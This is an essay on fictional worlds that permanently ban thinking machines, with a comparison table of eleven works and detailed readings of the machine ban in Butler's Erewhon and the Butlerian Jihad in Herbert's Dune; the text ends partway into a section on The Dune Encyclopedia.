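# Fictional worlds that banned thinking machines

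## What counts as a world that has banned thinking machines?

A few dozen works of science fiction describe societies that could build artificial minds but have permanently forbidden them. The best known is the empire of *Dune*, Frank Herbert's 1965 novel, which he followed with five sequels. Its people live on many planets and travel between the stars, yet they have no computers. Navigators plot the courses of starships with the help of a drug. A duke who wants a forecast turns to a Mentat, a person trained to do the calculation and analysis that computers once did. The empire's engineers could build computers, but the Orange Catholic Bible, a scripture merged from several religions, forbids them. Gwern's essay *Dune notes* quotes the commandment from Herbert's glossary: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

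The commandment dates from the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt in the empire's distant past that destroyed the thinking machines and forbade making new ones. "Thinking machine" is Herbert's phrase, and a convenient name for any machine that does the work of a mind. Samuel Butler had already imagined such a ban in *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country that wrecked its advanced machines for fear of what they would become. Many novels, games, films and television series have since added their own versions. TV Tropes, a volunteer-written catalogue of plot devices, lists more than thirty works or series under the heading of banned AI.

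### Three tests

That list is generous. It takes in a businessman who orders the recall of his own company's androids, and a cartoon superhero who warns his friends not to build a robot that invents pizzas. A narrower definition has three parts:

- Thinking machines are possible in the world of the story.
- A society there gave them up by decision.
- That society meant the ban to last.

The requirement that the machines be possible excludes worlds where the laws of nature prevent them. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics vary across the galaxy, and true machine intelligence is impossible in the region that contains Earth, so its absence there is not the result of a ban. *Erewhon* meets the requirement only loosely, because no one in Butler's country ever built a thinking machine. But one of its professors convinced his countrymen that the machines of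 his day would develop into conscious ones. It seems fair to count worlds where thinking machines are, or appear to be, within a society's reach, even if nobody has built one yet.

A fictional world counts as having banned thinking machines only if someone in it decided to exclude them. Much older science fiction has spaceships but no computers worth the name because the writers did not foresee them. According to *Computers*, an entry in the SF Encyclopedia, a standard reference work on the genre, even writers who had heard of the first electronic computers in the late 1940s mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor. In John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959), programs are on packs of punched cards in 2044, though no law forbids better machines.

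The Noon Universe, the shared setting of several novels by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, is a harder case. Its engineers once built a self-aware computer, the Massachusetts Machine, and switched it off after four minutes. According to TV Tropes, the machine itself is banned and nobody on Earth has dared to build another, but there is no general ban on artificial minds. Since no one ever decided to give up thinking machines in general, the Noon Universe falls just outside the definition.

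The final test, that the ban be meant to last, excludes most robot-uprising stories, because an uprising counts only if the winners go on to make a standing rule. SF Encyclopedia notes that revolts against a mechanical mind that rules society have long been common in the genre. Examples include Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970). Levin's hero destroys the computer that governs the world, and the novel ends before readers learn what law, if any, the survivors made about the next computer.

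A world counts if it intended its ban to be permanent, even if the ban later ends. The Federation in *Star Trek: Picard* qualifies because it set no time limit when it banned synthetic life, although it lifts the ban at the end of the first season. A pause does not count, because whoever declares it also says what will end it, such as a date or a proof that the machines are safe. A permanent ban has no such condition and can end only if someone repeals or breaks it.

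Isaac Asimov's story collection *I, Robot* (1950) is a borderline case. Most governments in it forbid robots on Earth between 2003 and 2007, except for scientific research. People fear for their jobs, and TV Tropes adds that the new talking robots unsettle them. Thinking machines are possible in this world, and governments chose to restrict them. But robots may still work on other worlds, and the dates suggest the ban lasted only a few years. It may have lasted longer, since another of Asimov's robot stories, "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", also involves a law against robots on Earth. The collection's final story is better evidence than the dates that governments had not given up thinking machines, because by 2052 four great computers, known as the Machines, manage the whole planet's economy.

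### AI, narrow AI and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) today means any computer system that does tasks people need intelligence to do. Narrow AI is powerful at particular tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, but has no general intelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work.

Novelists usually mean something stronger by "AI" than engineers do. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines *artificial intelligence* as a program or system that reasons in a way people regard as equivalent to a human being, or simply as a sentient computer. Its early quotations include a line from the 1969 magazine serial of Herbert's *Dune Messiah*. A ban on "AI" in this sense could leave a chess program or a route planner legal.

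A world can also permit AI and forbid only superintelligence, as in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). Companies there may own AIs but may not let them become more intelligent. Agents of the Turing Registry, a police force that works under international treaties, arrest the hacker Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". Another character explains, in a passage that the novelist Rudy Rucker copied into his reading notes, that the Registry wipes an AI the moment it starts working out how to make itself smarter. *Neuromancer* therefore meets the definition for superintelligence but not for AI in general. It still belongs with the other cases because its society could build superintelligence and intends never to do so.

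### Eleven worlds

| World | Date and medium | What the ban covers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | 1872, novel | All recent machinery and all new inventions | A scholar's argument that machines would supplant humanity |
| *Dune* | 1965 onwards, novels | Computers and thinking machines | Machines had let their owners enslave other people |
| *Neuromancer* | 1984, novel | Making an AI more intelligent | Fear of what an AI would become if it were free to grow |
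| *Warhammer 40,000* | 1987 onwards, tabletop game | All machine intelligence | Humanity's own machines nearly wiped it out |
| *Halo* (the Covenant) | 2001 onwards, video games | AI, with rare exceptions | An AI betrayed the ancient race that the Covenant worships |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | 2003 onwards, television | AI research and, for a time, networked computers | War with the Cylons, robots of human make |
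| *The Algebraist* | 2004, novel | All AI | A machine war thousands of years earlier |
| *Mass Effect* | 2007 onwards, video games | Self-aware AI, except under licence | The geth, a race of machine workers, defeated their makers |
| The Sun Eater series | 2018 onwards, novels | Artificial minds, which its people call daimons | An ancient war against a machine-ruled state |
| *Star Trek: Picard* | 2020 onwards, television | Synthetic life-forms | Synthetic workers destroyed the colonies and shipyards on Mars |
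| *The Creator* | 2023, film | AI, in the United States and its allies | A nuclear explosion in Los Angeles, which the government blames on AI |

The word "world" is used loosely here, because the bans in these stories seldom bind everyone. In Gareth Edwards's film *The Creator*, the countries of New Asia still live with robots while the United States hunts them. The Covenant, an alliance of alien species in the *Halo* games, forbids AI and fights humans who use it freely. Some bans also have exceptions where they apply. Mass Effect Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI in *Mass Effect* as a self-aware computing system that can learn and make its own decisions. The interstellar government on the Citadel, a giant space station, outlaws such systems, but by 2183 it has licensed four corporations to develop them for research.

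### War, human masters, and an argument about the future

The reasons in the last column fall into three kinds. The most common, given by eight of the eleven societies, is a war with the machines or a single attack by them: *Warhammer 40,000*, *Halo*, *Battlestar Galactica*, *The Algebraist*, *Mass Effect*, the Sun Eater novels, *Picard* and *The Creator*. The event that a society gives as its reason is its founding catastrophe. In *Battlestar Galactica*, which opens forty years into a truce, the war is still in living memory. In Iain M. Banks's *The Algebraist*, it took place about seven thousand years before the story, according to a 2025 review by the blogger SelfAwarePatterns. The Covenant in *Halo* points to an attack on others, in which the AI Mendicant Bias turned against the Forerunners, a vanished race whom the Covenant takes for gods.

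The stated reason for a ban may not be the true one, and several of these works cast doubt on theirs. In *Picard*, a secret society of Romulans, old rivals of the Federation, staged the attack on Mars to bring about the ban. TV Tropes reports a similar suspicion in *The Algebraist*, where a surviving AI maintains that the ruling power provoked the machine war by faking attacks. Nobody in the novel confirms this. In *The Creator*, the claim that a human coding error caused the Los Angeles explosion also comes from a machine. The *Mass Effect* war really happened, but according to the game's own encyclopedia, reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, the makers struck first. The geth showed signs of evolving on their own, the quarians who had built them tried to exterminate them, and the geth won. Galactic society concluded that AI is dangerous, though a reader could as easily blame the quarians.

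*Dune* is the only world in the table whose people rose against human masters who owned the machines. In the passages that Gwern collects from Herbert's novels, people turned their thinking over to machines, hoping this would free them, but other people with machines enslaved them. (Prequels by other writers, from 2002 onwards, replaced this with a war against a tyrannical AI.) The difference affects what a ban is supposed to achieve, since destroying the machines removes the danger if the machines were the enemy, but only takes away a tool if the enemy was their owners.

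The bans in *Erewhon* and *Neuromancer* did not follow a catastrophe caused by machines. Butler's country had a civil war over machinery, but people fought on both sides, and a book caused it. The country banned machines because, although they were still harmless, they were improving very fast, and it seemed prudent to stop them while it was still possible. The Turing agents in *Neuromancer* reason similarly. One of them, Michele, tells Case that he doesn't care about his species, and that for thousands of years men have dreamed of "pacts with demons" which only now are possible. She is speaking of what the AI would do if it got free, and doesn't mention anything an AI has already done.

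These three kinds do not cover every case. In Alastair Reynolds's Revelation Space novels, most worlds restrict or ban AI research, partly on the grounds that using an AI means enslaving a mind, so a ban protects machines as well as humans. The Idirans of Banks's *Consider Phlebas* (1987) oppose AI on religious grounds, and people on Asimov's Earth worried about unemployment.

Eight out of eleven also doesn't measure the genre as a whole, because these are famous cases. Anyone who looks for more will probably start from catalogues that have the same bias. The TV Tropes entry on banned AI begins with a robot war that humanity barely won, as if that were part of the definition. A contributor with that picture in mind may never think of adding a book like *Erewhon*, which is missing from the list.

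Even so, the dates in the table suggest a trend. The three oldest worlds give some other reason for the ban, while every world from 1987 onwards bases it on a war or an attack. Herbert and Gibson could have used a machine war too, since artificial brains were already turning on their creators in the pulp magazines of the 1920s, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926). Machine wars may appeal to authors partly because a sentence of backstory is enough to explain them, whereas Butler, who had no war with machines to point to, needed three chapters to make the case.

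## How did the ban in Samuel Butler's Erewhon come about?

### From a newspaper letter to a novel

Samuel Butler was running a sheep farm in New Zealand when he first proposed destroying machines. He had sailed from England in 1859, weeks before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and he read the book soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

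In the letter, Butler described machinery as a new kingdom of life that had followed animals as animals had followed plants. It had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had changed. People decided which machines survived, so usefulness to humans took the place of natural selection. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were also gaining the power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this to become for them what intellect is for people. He concluded that humanity was creating its own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would be kind masters because they would need people to feed and repair them.

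Butler nevertheless called for "war to the death" and wanted his readers to destroy every machine. He argued that if anyone called this impossible, the objection proved that people were already slaves, so no answer could have satisfied him. He was probably enjoying himself, since he remarks in the same letter that courtship and marriage between steam engines seem a long way off.

Butler rewrote the piece twice. An enlarged version, "The Mechanical Creation", appeared in a London paper, the *Reasoner*, in July 1865. Butler recalled in his 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon* that a friend suggested in 1870 that he string this and some other papers into a book. He worked on it only on Sundays. One publisher turned it down, and another published it at the end of March 1872.

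In Butler's *Erewhon*, a treatise persuaded the country to give up its machines centuries before the narrator arrives. An unnamed professor of "hypothetics" wrote it. Hypothetics, the main subject at Erewhon's universities, trains students to answer questions about strange and impossible events. The narrator, a young Englishman who finds the unknown country after crossing a mountain range, receives a copy of the treatise from a scholar there. The narrator's translation, "The Book of the Machines", takes up most of chapters XXIII to XXV in the revised edition.

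### The professor's case against the machines

The professor begins with the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have been sure that nothing conscious could ever come of it. Since consciousness did arise from matter that had none, the professor thinks it rash to say that no further kind of mind can appear. A new kind might differ from ours as much as an animal's mind differs from a plant's.

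He then looks for signs of its approach and finds them in the more advanced machines. These may have little consciousness now, but a mollusc doesn't have much either. He also asks how anyone can be sure where consciousness starts. A fly-eating plant closes its petals on an insect but not on a drop of rain. A potato in a dark cellar grows shoots towards the window. If behaviour like this contains some germ of consciousness, a steam engine may contain one too. If it doesn't, then conscious humans are descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from today's machines in the same way. This dilemma shows that present machines' lack of consciousness doesn't rule out conscious ones later, but it gives no reason to expect them.

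The professor's argument rests on how fast machines are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, while machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. He says more than once that he fears this speed, not any existing machine. He thinks people can't keep up, since nobody expects babies to start learning calculus from their nurses. Calculating machines already beat the best university prizemen at sums, and they don't get tired. Some of his countrymen trust that man's moral influence will keep the machines in order, but he doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

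The professor argues that machines have a reproductive system, even though they don't have young, because other machines make nearly all of them. People have to help, but he points out that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The machine that makes thimbles is not itself a thimble, but a butterfly doesn't produce butterflies directly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. He compares a complicated machine to a city. No steam engine ever built another, but specialised "breeders" make each of its parts, and other machinery puts them together.

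The professor relies much less on comparisons with nature when he explains how machines improve. He argues that animals progress by struggling with one another, but machines can't, so people struggle for them. Anyone who fails to adopt the best machinery and scrap the worst falls behind his competitors. It is therefore sensible for each person to adopt better machines, and the machines advance whether or not anybody wants the final result. The argument would work equally well if machines never became conscious.

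The professor also responds to the claim that an engine has no will of its own because it must go when the driver starts it. He argues that the driver has to go as well, since he would stop driving if his employers stopped giving him food and warmth, much as the engine stops without coal. The professor thinks every human action follows from a person's constitution and circumstances, so the difference between a man and a machine is mostly one of degree.

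Meanwhile people come to need the machines more and more. The professor estimates that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine disappeared overnight, including knives and clothing, and people forgot how to make new ones. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so giving it up would bring anarchy, as though the population had doubled with no more food. Stokers, miners and coal merchants already spend their lives looking after engines. The change will be too slow for anyone to resent, and people will not be alerted to it by a battle.

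He therefore concludes that the country should destroy its more advanced machines while it still can. He wants people to get rid of as many machines as they can do without, but not all of them, because people would die without any. In 1863, Butler had called for the destruction of all machines.

The professor knows that many people would accept a comfortable subjection to machines, and he sets out their view at length. They argue that machines will need servants, so they will rule us firmly but treat us kindly, as we treat our domestic animals, except that they won't eat us. The change may take ten thousand years or ten times as long, and by then our descendants will be better fed and clothed than we are, so we have no reason to resent it. This is close to what Butler himself had predicted in the letter to *The Press*. The professor's reply is surprisingly weak. He says that he has nothing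 in common with people who can argue this way, that the thought of machines surpassing his race horrifies him, and that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his remotest ancestors had not been human. Yet he has just spent many pages arguing from the evolution of conscious creatures out of unconscious matter, which implies that a great many of his ancestors were not human.

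### Machines as limbs

Only one writer in Erewhon, also unnamed, made a serious attempt to answer him. This writer argued that machines are parts of the human body that lie outside it. He called man a "machinate mammal" because, unlike other animals, man has many limbs that are not attached to his body. To him, a spade lengthens the digger's forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory. A train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own together. On this view, machines can't replace humanity because they are how humanity is now evolving.

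He reaches the odd conclusion that rich people are more highly organised creatures than poor people because they can afford more limbs, and that the respect the poor show them resembles a dog's respect for man. The Erewhonians took up his suggestion to classify men by horsepower, and the narrator later stays with a merchant of "at least 500,000 horse-power". The writer also saw one serious danger in machines: they might make life so easy that people of poor physique would survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body was a useless leftover attached to its machinery.

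Butler had worked out this defence himself in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken meditation"), an article for *The Press* reprinted in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In it he says that an earlier correspondent, who was Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living things and to expect them to triumph over mankind. In 1901 he remembered this second article as appearing shortly after the first, but *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the early history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, dates it to 29 July 1865, two years after the first.

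The defender describes the machines of Butler's day better than the professor does. Neither a spade nor a train wants anything. The professor's examples of clover and potatoes show that words like "life" and "reproduction" can be stretched to cover a steam engine, but that doesn't give the engine any purposes. Still, the professor has said that he isn't afraid of present machines. To answer him, the defender would need to show that a limb can't become independent of its owner, however well it learns to feed and regulate itself, and he doesn't try. Nor does he argue, in the narrator's summary, that destroying machines would be a kind of amputation, which seems the best argument against the ban that his theory offers.

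The professor therefore has the stronger argument about what machines might become, but he is less convincing about what to do. He speaks of twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years to show how far machines could progress, while the suffering he asks his readers to accept would start immediately. He doesn't want to leave the job to a later generation because dependence on machines keeps growing, so each delay makes the break more painful. That could justify acting early, but how early depends on how quickly people are losing the ability to stop, and he never estimates this. The Erewhonians thought he had won the argument and didn't press him on this point.

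### How the country settled on 271 years

At the end of his treatise, the professor asks his countrymen to destroy all the improvements of the last three hundred years. He would prefer five hundred but accepts the need to compromise, and he warns that anything less than three hundred will be insufficient. The ban that follows covers the last 271 years.

The parties settled on a limit of 271 years after arguing for several years over whether to save the mangle, a machine with rollers for pressing laundry that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled that it was dangerous and chose a limit just long enough to ban it, so the mangle was presumably a little under 271 years old.

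The law allowed machinery that had been in use for more than 271 years and banned everything newer. It also forbade all further inventions and improvements, so the list of permitted machines could never grow. Other fictional bans usually define a forbidden machine by what it does, but Erewhon's goes by age. This makes the law easy to apply, since nobody has to decide whether a device might one day develop a mind. But age has little to do with the professor's fear that machines would come to rule the earth. The law treats a laundry press exactly like a calculating engine, even though the press is unlikely to evolve into such a machine.

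Erewhon's punishment for inventors reflects its custom of punishing illness and treating crime as a disease. A man who catches a disease before he is seventy is tried before a jury, while an embezzler gets sympathy from his friends and treatment from a "straightener", a kind of moral doctor. Under these customs, an inventor might have expected sympathy too. Instead, the law treats him as if he had typhus fever, which Erewhonians regard as one of the worst crimes, though everyone knows this is a legal fiction. According to Butler's narrator, this is the only case in which they confuse mental and physical disease.

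### War, and the peace that followed

The settlement brought deep misery at first, and a movement to reverse it nearly succeeded. The "machinists" and "anti-machinists" fought a civil war that lasted many years and is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists used every modern weapon they had and invented several new ones, on the advice of the university's Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion. After their victory they wiped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops along with every treatise on mechanics. The narrator is surprised that they left any machines at all, and credits the same professors, who refused to let the victors follow their principles to the logical conclusion.

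Butler dates these events to about four hundred years before the narrator's visit in one chapter and about five hundred in another. He admits in the preface to his second edition that the book has many inconsistencies and blames them on the Erewhonians.

The narrator learns of the ban by breaking it. Soon after he enters the country, officials search him and find his watch. The magistrate looks at it with an expression the narrator first takes for fear, then recognises as hatred. He leads the narrator to a room in the town museum filled mostly with broken machinery, including pieces of steam engines and a carriage designed for iron rails, all several hundred years old. One case holds clocks and a few old watches. The magistrate calms down when the narrator offers to leave his own watch there, but still sends him to prison, where his language teacher tells him that possessing a watch is almost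 as bad as having typhus.

He stays there for about three months and then goes free, mainly because the queen wants to meet him and because Erewhonians admire fair hair. Breaches of the machine law have become so rare that the authorities can be lenient with a foreigner. But months later, when the narrator has fallen out of favour at court, the king begins to bring up the watch again.

Most of the anger about machines had cooled about two hundred years before the narrator's visit. Erewhonian scholars then began to search for surviving fragments and write studies of what each machine had done. They studied the machines as an English antiquary might study flint arrowheads, and no sane person thought of using them again. The scholar who gives the narrator the treatise is the country's leading expert. When he examines the narrator's tobacco pipe, he is delighted by the little knob under the bowl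 and identifies it as a rudimentary organ. He says it must once have been a broad base that kept the hot pipe from marking the table.

The narrator judges the Erewhonians to be about as advanced as Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century. They fight with pikes and bows and cross large rivers by ferry. A single horse pulls his carriage to the capital at thirty or thirty-five miles a day, and the last stretch of the road was formerly a railway. His host's garden looks out on the ruins of the old station. But the Erewhonians have printed books, good inns and well-cultivated fields, and they are the healthiest and most beautiful people he has ever seen.

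Erewhon's laws against illness, as well as its ban on machines, could explain why its people look so healthy and strong. Erewhonians imprison the sick and hide their own illnesses as well as they can, so a traveller would see a healthy population whatever its technology. On his first day the narrator meets two people who look unwell, and both are on their way to prison with hard labour. Butler still leaves open the possibility that life without machines keeps people fit. The man who defended machines had feared that they would let the weak survive, and Erewhon without machines is full of strong people.

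The narrator escapes in a balloon with the woman he loves. Almost thirty years later, in the preface to *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later* (1901), Butler explains that he had asked himself what the Erewhonians would make of a stranger who rose into the sky with an earthly bride. He concluded that they would take it for a miracle and found a new religion on it, with temples, priests and people who exploit the believers. He expected this to overturn many of the country's old opinions, but he does not say in the preface whether the ban on machines was among them.

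### Was Butler serious?

Some reviewers in 1872 thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin. This worried Butler enough that he wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to explain himself. He called the theory that machines will supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He said he had put it into the novel to show how easily a writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, a bishop, had defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Samuel Butler hadn't said so in the novel because he thought it already contained as much heresy as it could carry, and because an explanation would have spoiled the argument's plausibility.

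A month later he made the same point publicly in the preface to the second edition. He denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and wondered why no reviewer had spotted his real target, a book he criticized for its "specious misuse of analogy" but still didn't name.

Butler had some reason to play the chapters down, since he was apologising to Darwin, whom he greatly admired, but the novel supports his explanation. The professor's subject, hypothetics, is the study of impossible events, and he belongs to the Colleges of Unreason, a university system that Butler mocks for two chapters before the treatise. Immediately after the treatise, in the revised edition, the narrator says the Erewhonians are "easily led by the nose" and sacrifice common sense to logic whenever a philosopher appears. He then tells how a prophet persuaded them to give up meat, and how a professor of botany later argued that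 vegetables have much the same claim to protection as animals. Many Erewhonians suspect that the botanist secretly loved meat and only wanted to make the prophet's law look ridiculous. Butler had told Darwin that he was playing a similar trick with the machines.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. The same chapter presents the fear that machines will make the human body degenerate as Butler's own warning, though in the novel it comes from the writer who defends machines. If either of the two Erewhonian writers speaks for Butler, it is probably this defender. In the 1901 preface, Butler says that the idea of machines as limbs led him to a theory of life that he published in 1877 and still believed to be "quite sound". He makes no such claim for the argument that machines will take over.

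It seems unlikely that Butler meant Erewhon, published in 1872, as a warning about machines. He was parodying a way of arguing, and the parody needed an argument plausible enough to fool people. He was mocking the analogies with clover and potatoes. The points about competition and dependence barely use analogy, and including them in a parody doesn't make them false. The computing pioneer Alan Turing was among the later readers who took the prospect of machines taking control seriously.

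## What was the Butlerian Jihad in Dune, and whom was it against?

The Butlerian Jihad took place more than ten thousand years before *Dune* begins, and the characters in Frank Herbert's six *Dune* novels mention it only briefly. Herbert never describes its battles, names its leaders or explains the word "Butlerian." Many readers take the word as a reference to Samuel Butler, which seems likely because the ban closely resembles the one in Butler's *Erewhon*, but this is an inference.

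### What Herbert wrote

*Dune* (Herbert, 1965) gives the fullest explanation of the Jihad in its first chapter. The speaker is a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive order of women rigorously trained in mind and body. She has just made Paul Atreides, a duke's fifteen-year-old son, keep his hand in a box that causes terrible pain while she holds a poisoned needle to his neck. The order uses this test to separate humans from people it regards as animals. When Paul asks why she looks for humans, she answers, "To set you free." She tells him that when people handed their thinking over to machines, it did not free them but "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them".

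Paul replies by reciting the commandment, which in his wording forbids making a machine "in the likeness of a man's mind". The Reverend Mother recognises it from the Jihad and the Orange Catholic Bible, but she thinks the scripture should have said, "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind."

The novel contains three wordings. The glossary has "a human mind" where Paul says "a man's mind", but that difference doesn't seem to matter. The Reverend Mother's "counterfeit" could matter more, because a counterfeit has to pass for the original, not just resemble it as a likeness does. Under her version, a machine that did sums might be harmless as long as nobody accepted it as a substitute for a mind. But she doesn't explain the change, and characters in the sequels still quote the old wording.

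In the glossary, Herbert defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It lasted ninety-three years, from 201 to 108 B.G. ("before the Guild", the company that later gained a monopoly on space travel), although Herbert calls it "two generations of chaos" in an appendix on religion. According to the same appendix, people had been travelling in space for 110 centuries when it began.

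The same appendix contains what looks like the rebels' slogan. Herbert writes that the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and raised a new concept: "Man may not be replaced." Afterwards the leaders of religions "whose followers had spilled the blood of billions" began to meet, and their meetings eventually produced the Orange Catholic Bible.

The sequels add scattered remarks about the Jihad, most of which Gwern collects. In *Dune Messiah* (1969), Herbert writes that the Jihad wiped thinking machines from "most of the universe", and that people now direct some of their old distrust of computers at Mentats. Paul's sister Alia practises against a fencing machine, which still has an air of vice because an artificial intelligence once guided humanity. The Reverend Mother from the first novel is horrified when Paul offers to father a child by artificial insemination. She believes the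 lessons of the Jihad forbid breeding people like animals, although her own order runs a human breeding programme.

Paul's son, Leto II, is the closest thing in the novels to an eyewitness, because he inherits his ancestors' memories. In *Children of Dune* (1976) he relives the start of the Jihad and hears a preacher tell a congregation that humans must set their own guidelines and that machines cannot do this for them. The preacher calls the Jihad a "dump program" that will get rid of "the things which destroy us as humans".

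Leto explains the revolt again in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), after ruling the empire for about 3,500 years. "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines," he tells his chief servant. He says people had set the machines to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood "out of which we make living judgments". In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), Odrade, the head of the Bene Gesserit, identifies the force that drove the Jihad as "mob motivation".

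These passages would fit on two or three pages and leave basic questions open. Herbert's glossary mentions conscious robots, so some of the machines had minds, but it is unclear how capable they were. *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (DiTommaso, 1992) points to a scene in which the Mentat Piter de Vries tells his employer, Baron Harkonnen, that the baron could outperform the old computers. Piter may only be flattering him or showing off. No machine from before the Jihad kills anyone or pursues an aim of its own in the passages that Gwern collects.

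### A revolt against the machines' owners

On the plainest reading of the Reverend Mother's words, the enemy was a human ruling class that controlled the machines.

Herbert's other writing suggests that he worried about this. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a critical study from 1981, quotes a 1968 *San Francisco Examiner* article in which Herbert imagines what history books will say in 2068 about a violent revolt against computer control at the turn of the century. Someone had used stored data to harass people whose views differed from the majority's, and the rebels destroyed most of the computers and erased the data. The computers in this story only store information, and the persecutors are people. Herbert wrote the article three years after *Dune* came out, so it can't prove what he had in mind for the novel, but it shows that he could imagine a revolt against computers that weren't evil.

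Herbert was also fond of real computers. With the computer expert Max Barnard he wrote *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a guide to programming home computers. According to Touponce's *Frank Herbert* (1988), the title is what the programmer should say to the machine. In passages quoted by Gwern, Herbert says the idea that computer intelligence will one day defeat human intelligence is good drama but "ain't gonna happen". He blames how people use their tools and the beliefs they invest in them, and he questions the power structures that have grown around computer systems.

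If the owners were the problem, though, it is not obvious why the rebels banned the machines instead of sharing them out or giving them to better owners. Perhaps they thought any new owners would end up behaving like the old ones. The ban did not end domination. The empire of *Dune* still has a rigid class system, which Herbert's glossary sums up as "a place for every man and every man in his place", and the Harkonnens keep slaves.

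The Reverend Mother's account is probably the most quoted explanation of the Jihad, but it may be biased because her order has benefited from the ban. She tells Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, and that people then founded schools to train human talents. The two main surviving schools are the Spacing Guild and her own order, the Bene Gesserit. Computers that could analyse politics or keep track of bloodlines would compete with the order's skills, so she has a motive to say that the machines led to slavery.

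She may still be sincere. Paul, who has an unusual ability to sense when people believe what they are saying, thinks later in the conversation that she obviously believes her own words. But she could believe a story that her order had embellished over ten thousand years. Touponce argues that Herbert composed the series so that other voices qualify or undermine each speaker, which is a good reason not to treat one character's speech as the author's verdict.

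### A revolt against letting machines judge

In the Reverend Mother's account, people gave up their own thinking before they were enslaved. Most of the other passages are also about this step, including the slogan "Man may not be replaced" and the sermon in Leto's memory, neither of which objects to who owned the machines. Leto's "machine-attitude" is people's willingness to let a device decide what is beautiful or right. On this reading, the Jihad was against the habit of handing over judgment, and the rebels destroyed the machines because the machines were what people handed it to.

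O'Reilly's everyday example of the habit is a feverish patient who believes the thermometer and ignores how he feels. In O'Reilly's view, the Jihad led to "a new science of the subjective", in which the Bene Gesserit, the Mentats and the Guild's navigators learned to trust their inner awareness. O'Reilly also finds a related idea in several of Herbert's books from the 1960s, that science can become a religion when people use it to hide from the unknown, and that its false god eventually turns on the worshippers. This fits the appendix's phrase about a god of machine-logic.

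The choice between these two readings matters most for a machine that everyone owns equally and that always gives fair, correct answers. People who feared the owners would have no objection to it. The preacher in Leto's memory would object just as strongly, because people would still be letting a machine set their guidelines, and they might do so more readily if it was never wrong.

Gwern's page argues for a revolt of this sort and against a robot uprising. One of its arguments relies on Alia, who also has her ancestors' memories. In *Children of Dune* she is tired of her husband, a Mentat, and longs for a "compliant machine" to advise her, because she thinks one could never distrust a machine. A machine that advised her as well as a Mentat would have to be a powerful AI. If such an AI had once enslaved humanity, Alia would remember it and would hardly trust machines. The argument is clever,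 but Alia is a poor witness because, by this point in the novel, the memory of her grandfather, Baron Harkonnen, has taken possession of her mind and her judgment is failing.

The case doesn't depend on her, however. The preacher, Leto and the appendix all describe people who felt diminished. The masters the Reverend Mother describes fit easily as the next stage, because once people had stopped thinking for themselves, whoever controlled the machines could rule them. This reading seems to account for the most passages.

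In his explanation, Leto praises the freedom to make living judgments, but he is a tyrant whose subjects worship him as a god, and he has spent thousands of years making their most important decisions for them. After destroying the machines, people still wanted something else to decide for them.

### A warning about holy wars

Herbert called the revolt a jihad, and the series is largely about the harm that holy wars do. In *Dune*, Paul foresees that the desert people who take him for a messiah will wage war across the galaxy in his name, and he fails to prevent it. In *Dune Messiah*, he estimates that the war has killed sixty-one billion people. Touponce writes that Herbert was less interested in Paul as a charismatic hero than in the damage such heroes do.

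The Butlerian Jihad looks like an earlier case of the same thing. Herbert describes chaos and billions of deaths, and in the appendix he writes that survivors found their gods and rituals full of fear. Odrade's phrase about mob motivation, from the last of his six Dune novels, is the least flattering description of the rebels in any of them. It suggests a crowd that had found something to hate and might not have considered which machines did any harm.

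Two things count against making this the main point. Odrade's remark is about what drove the revolt, and a mob can have a real grievance. Herbert also makes the results partly admirable. The trained minds that replaced the machines are among the most attractive inventions in *Dune*, and the Reverend Mother plausibly claims that nobody would have developed them if computers had still been available. Herbert probably intended readers to find the Jihad both horrifying and understandable. He shows the harm the movement did without ever saying that people should have kept the machines.

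### The Dune Encyclopedia

The first detailed account of the Jihad appeared in *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a collection of invented scholarship about the *Dune* universe, written by others while Herbert was still alive. Its editor, Willis McNelly, was an English professor and a friend of Herbert's. In the encyclopedia, the revolt is named after Jehanne Butler, a Bene Gesserit-trained priestess on the planet Komos.

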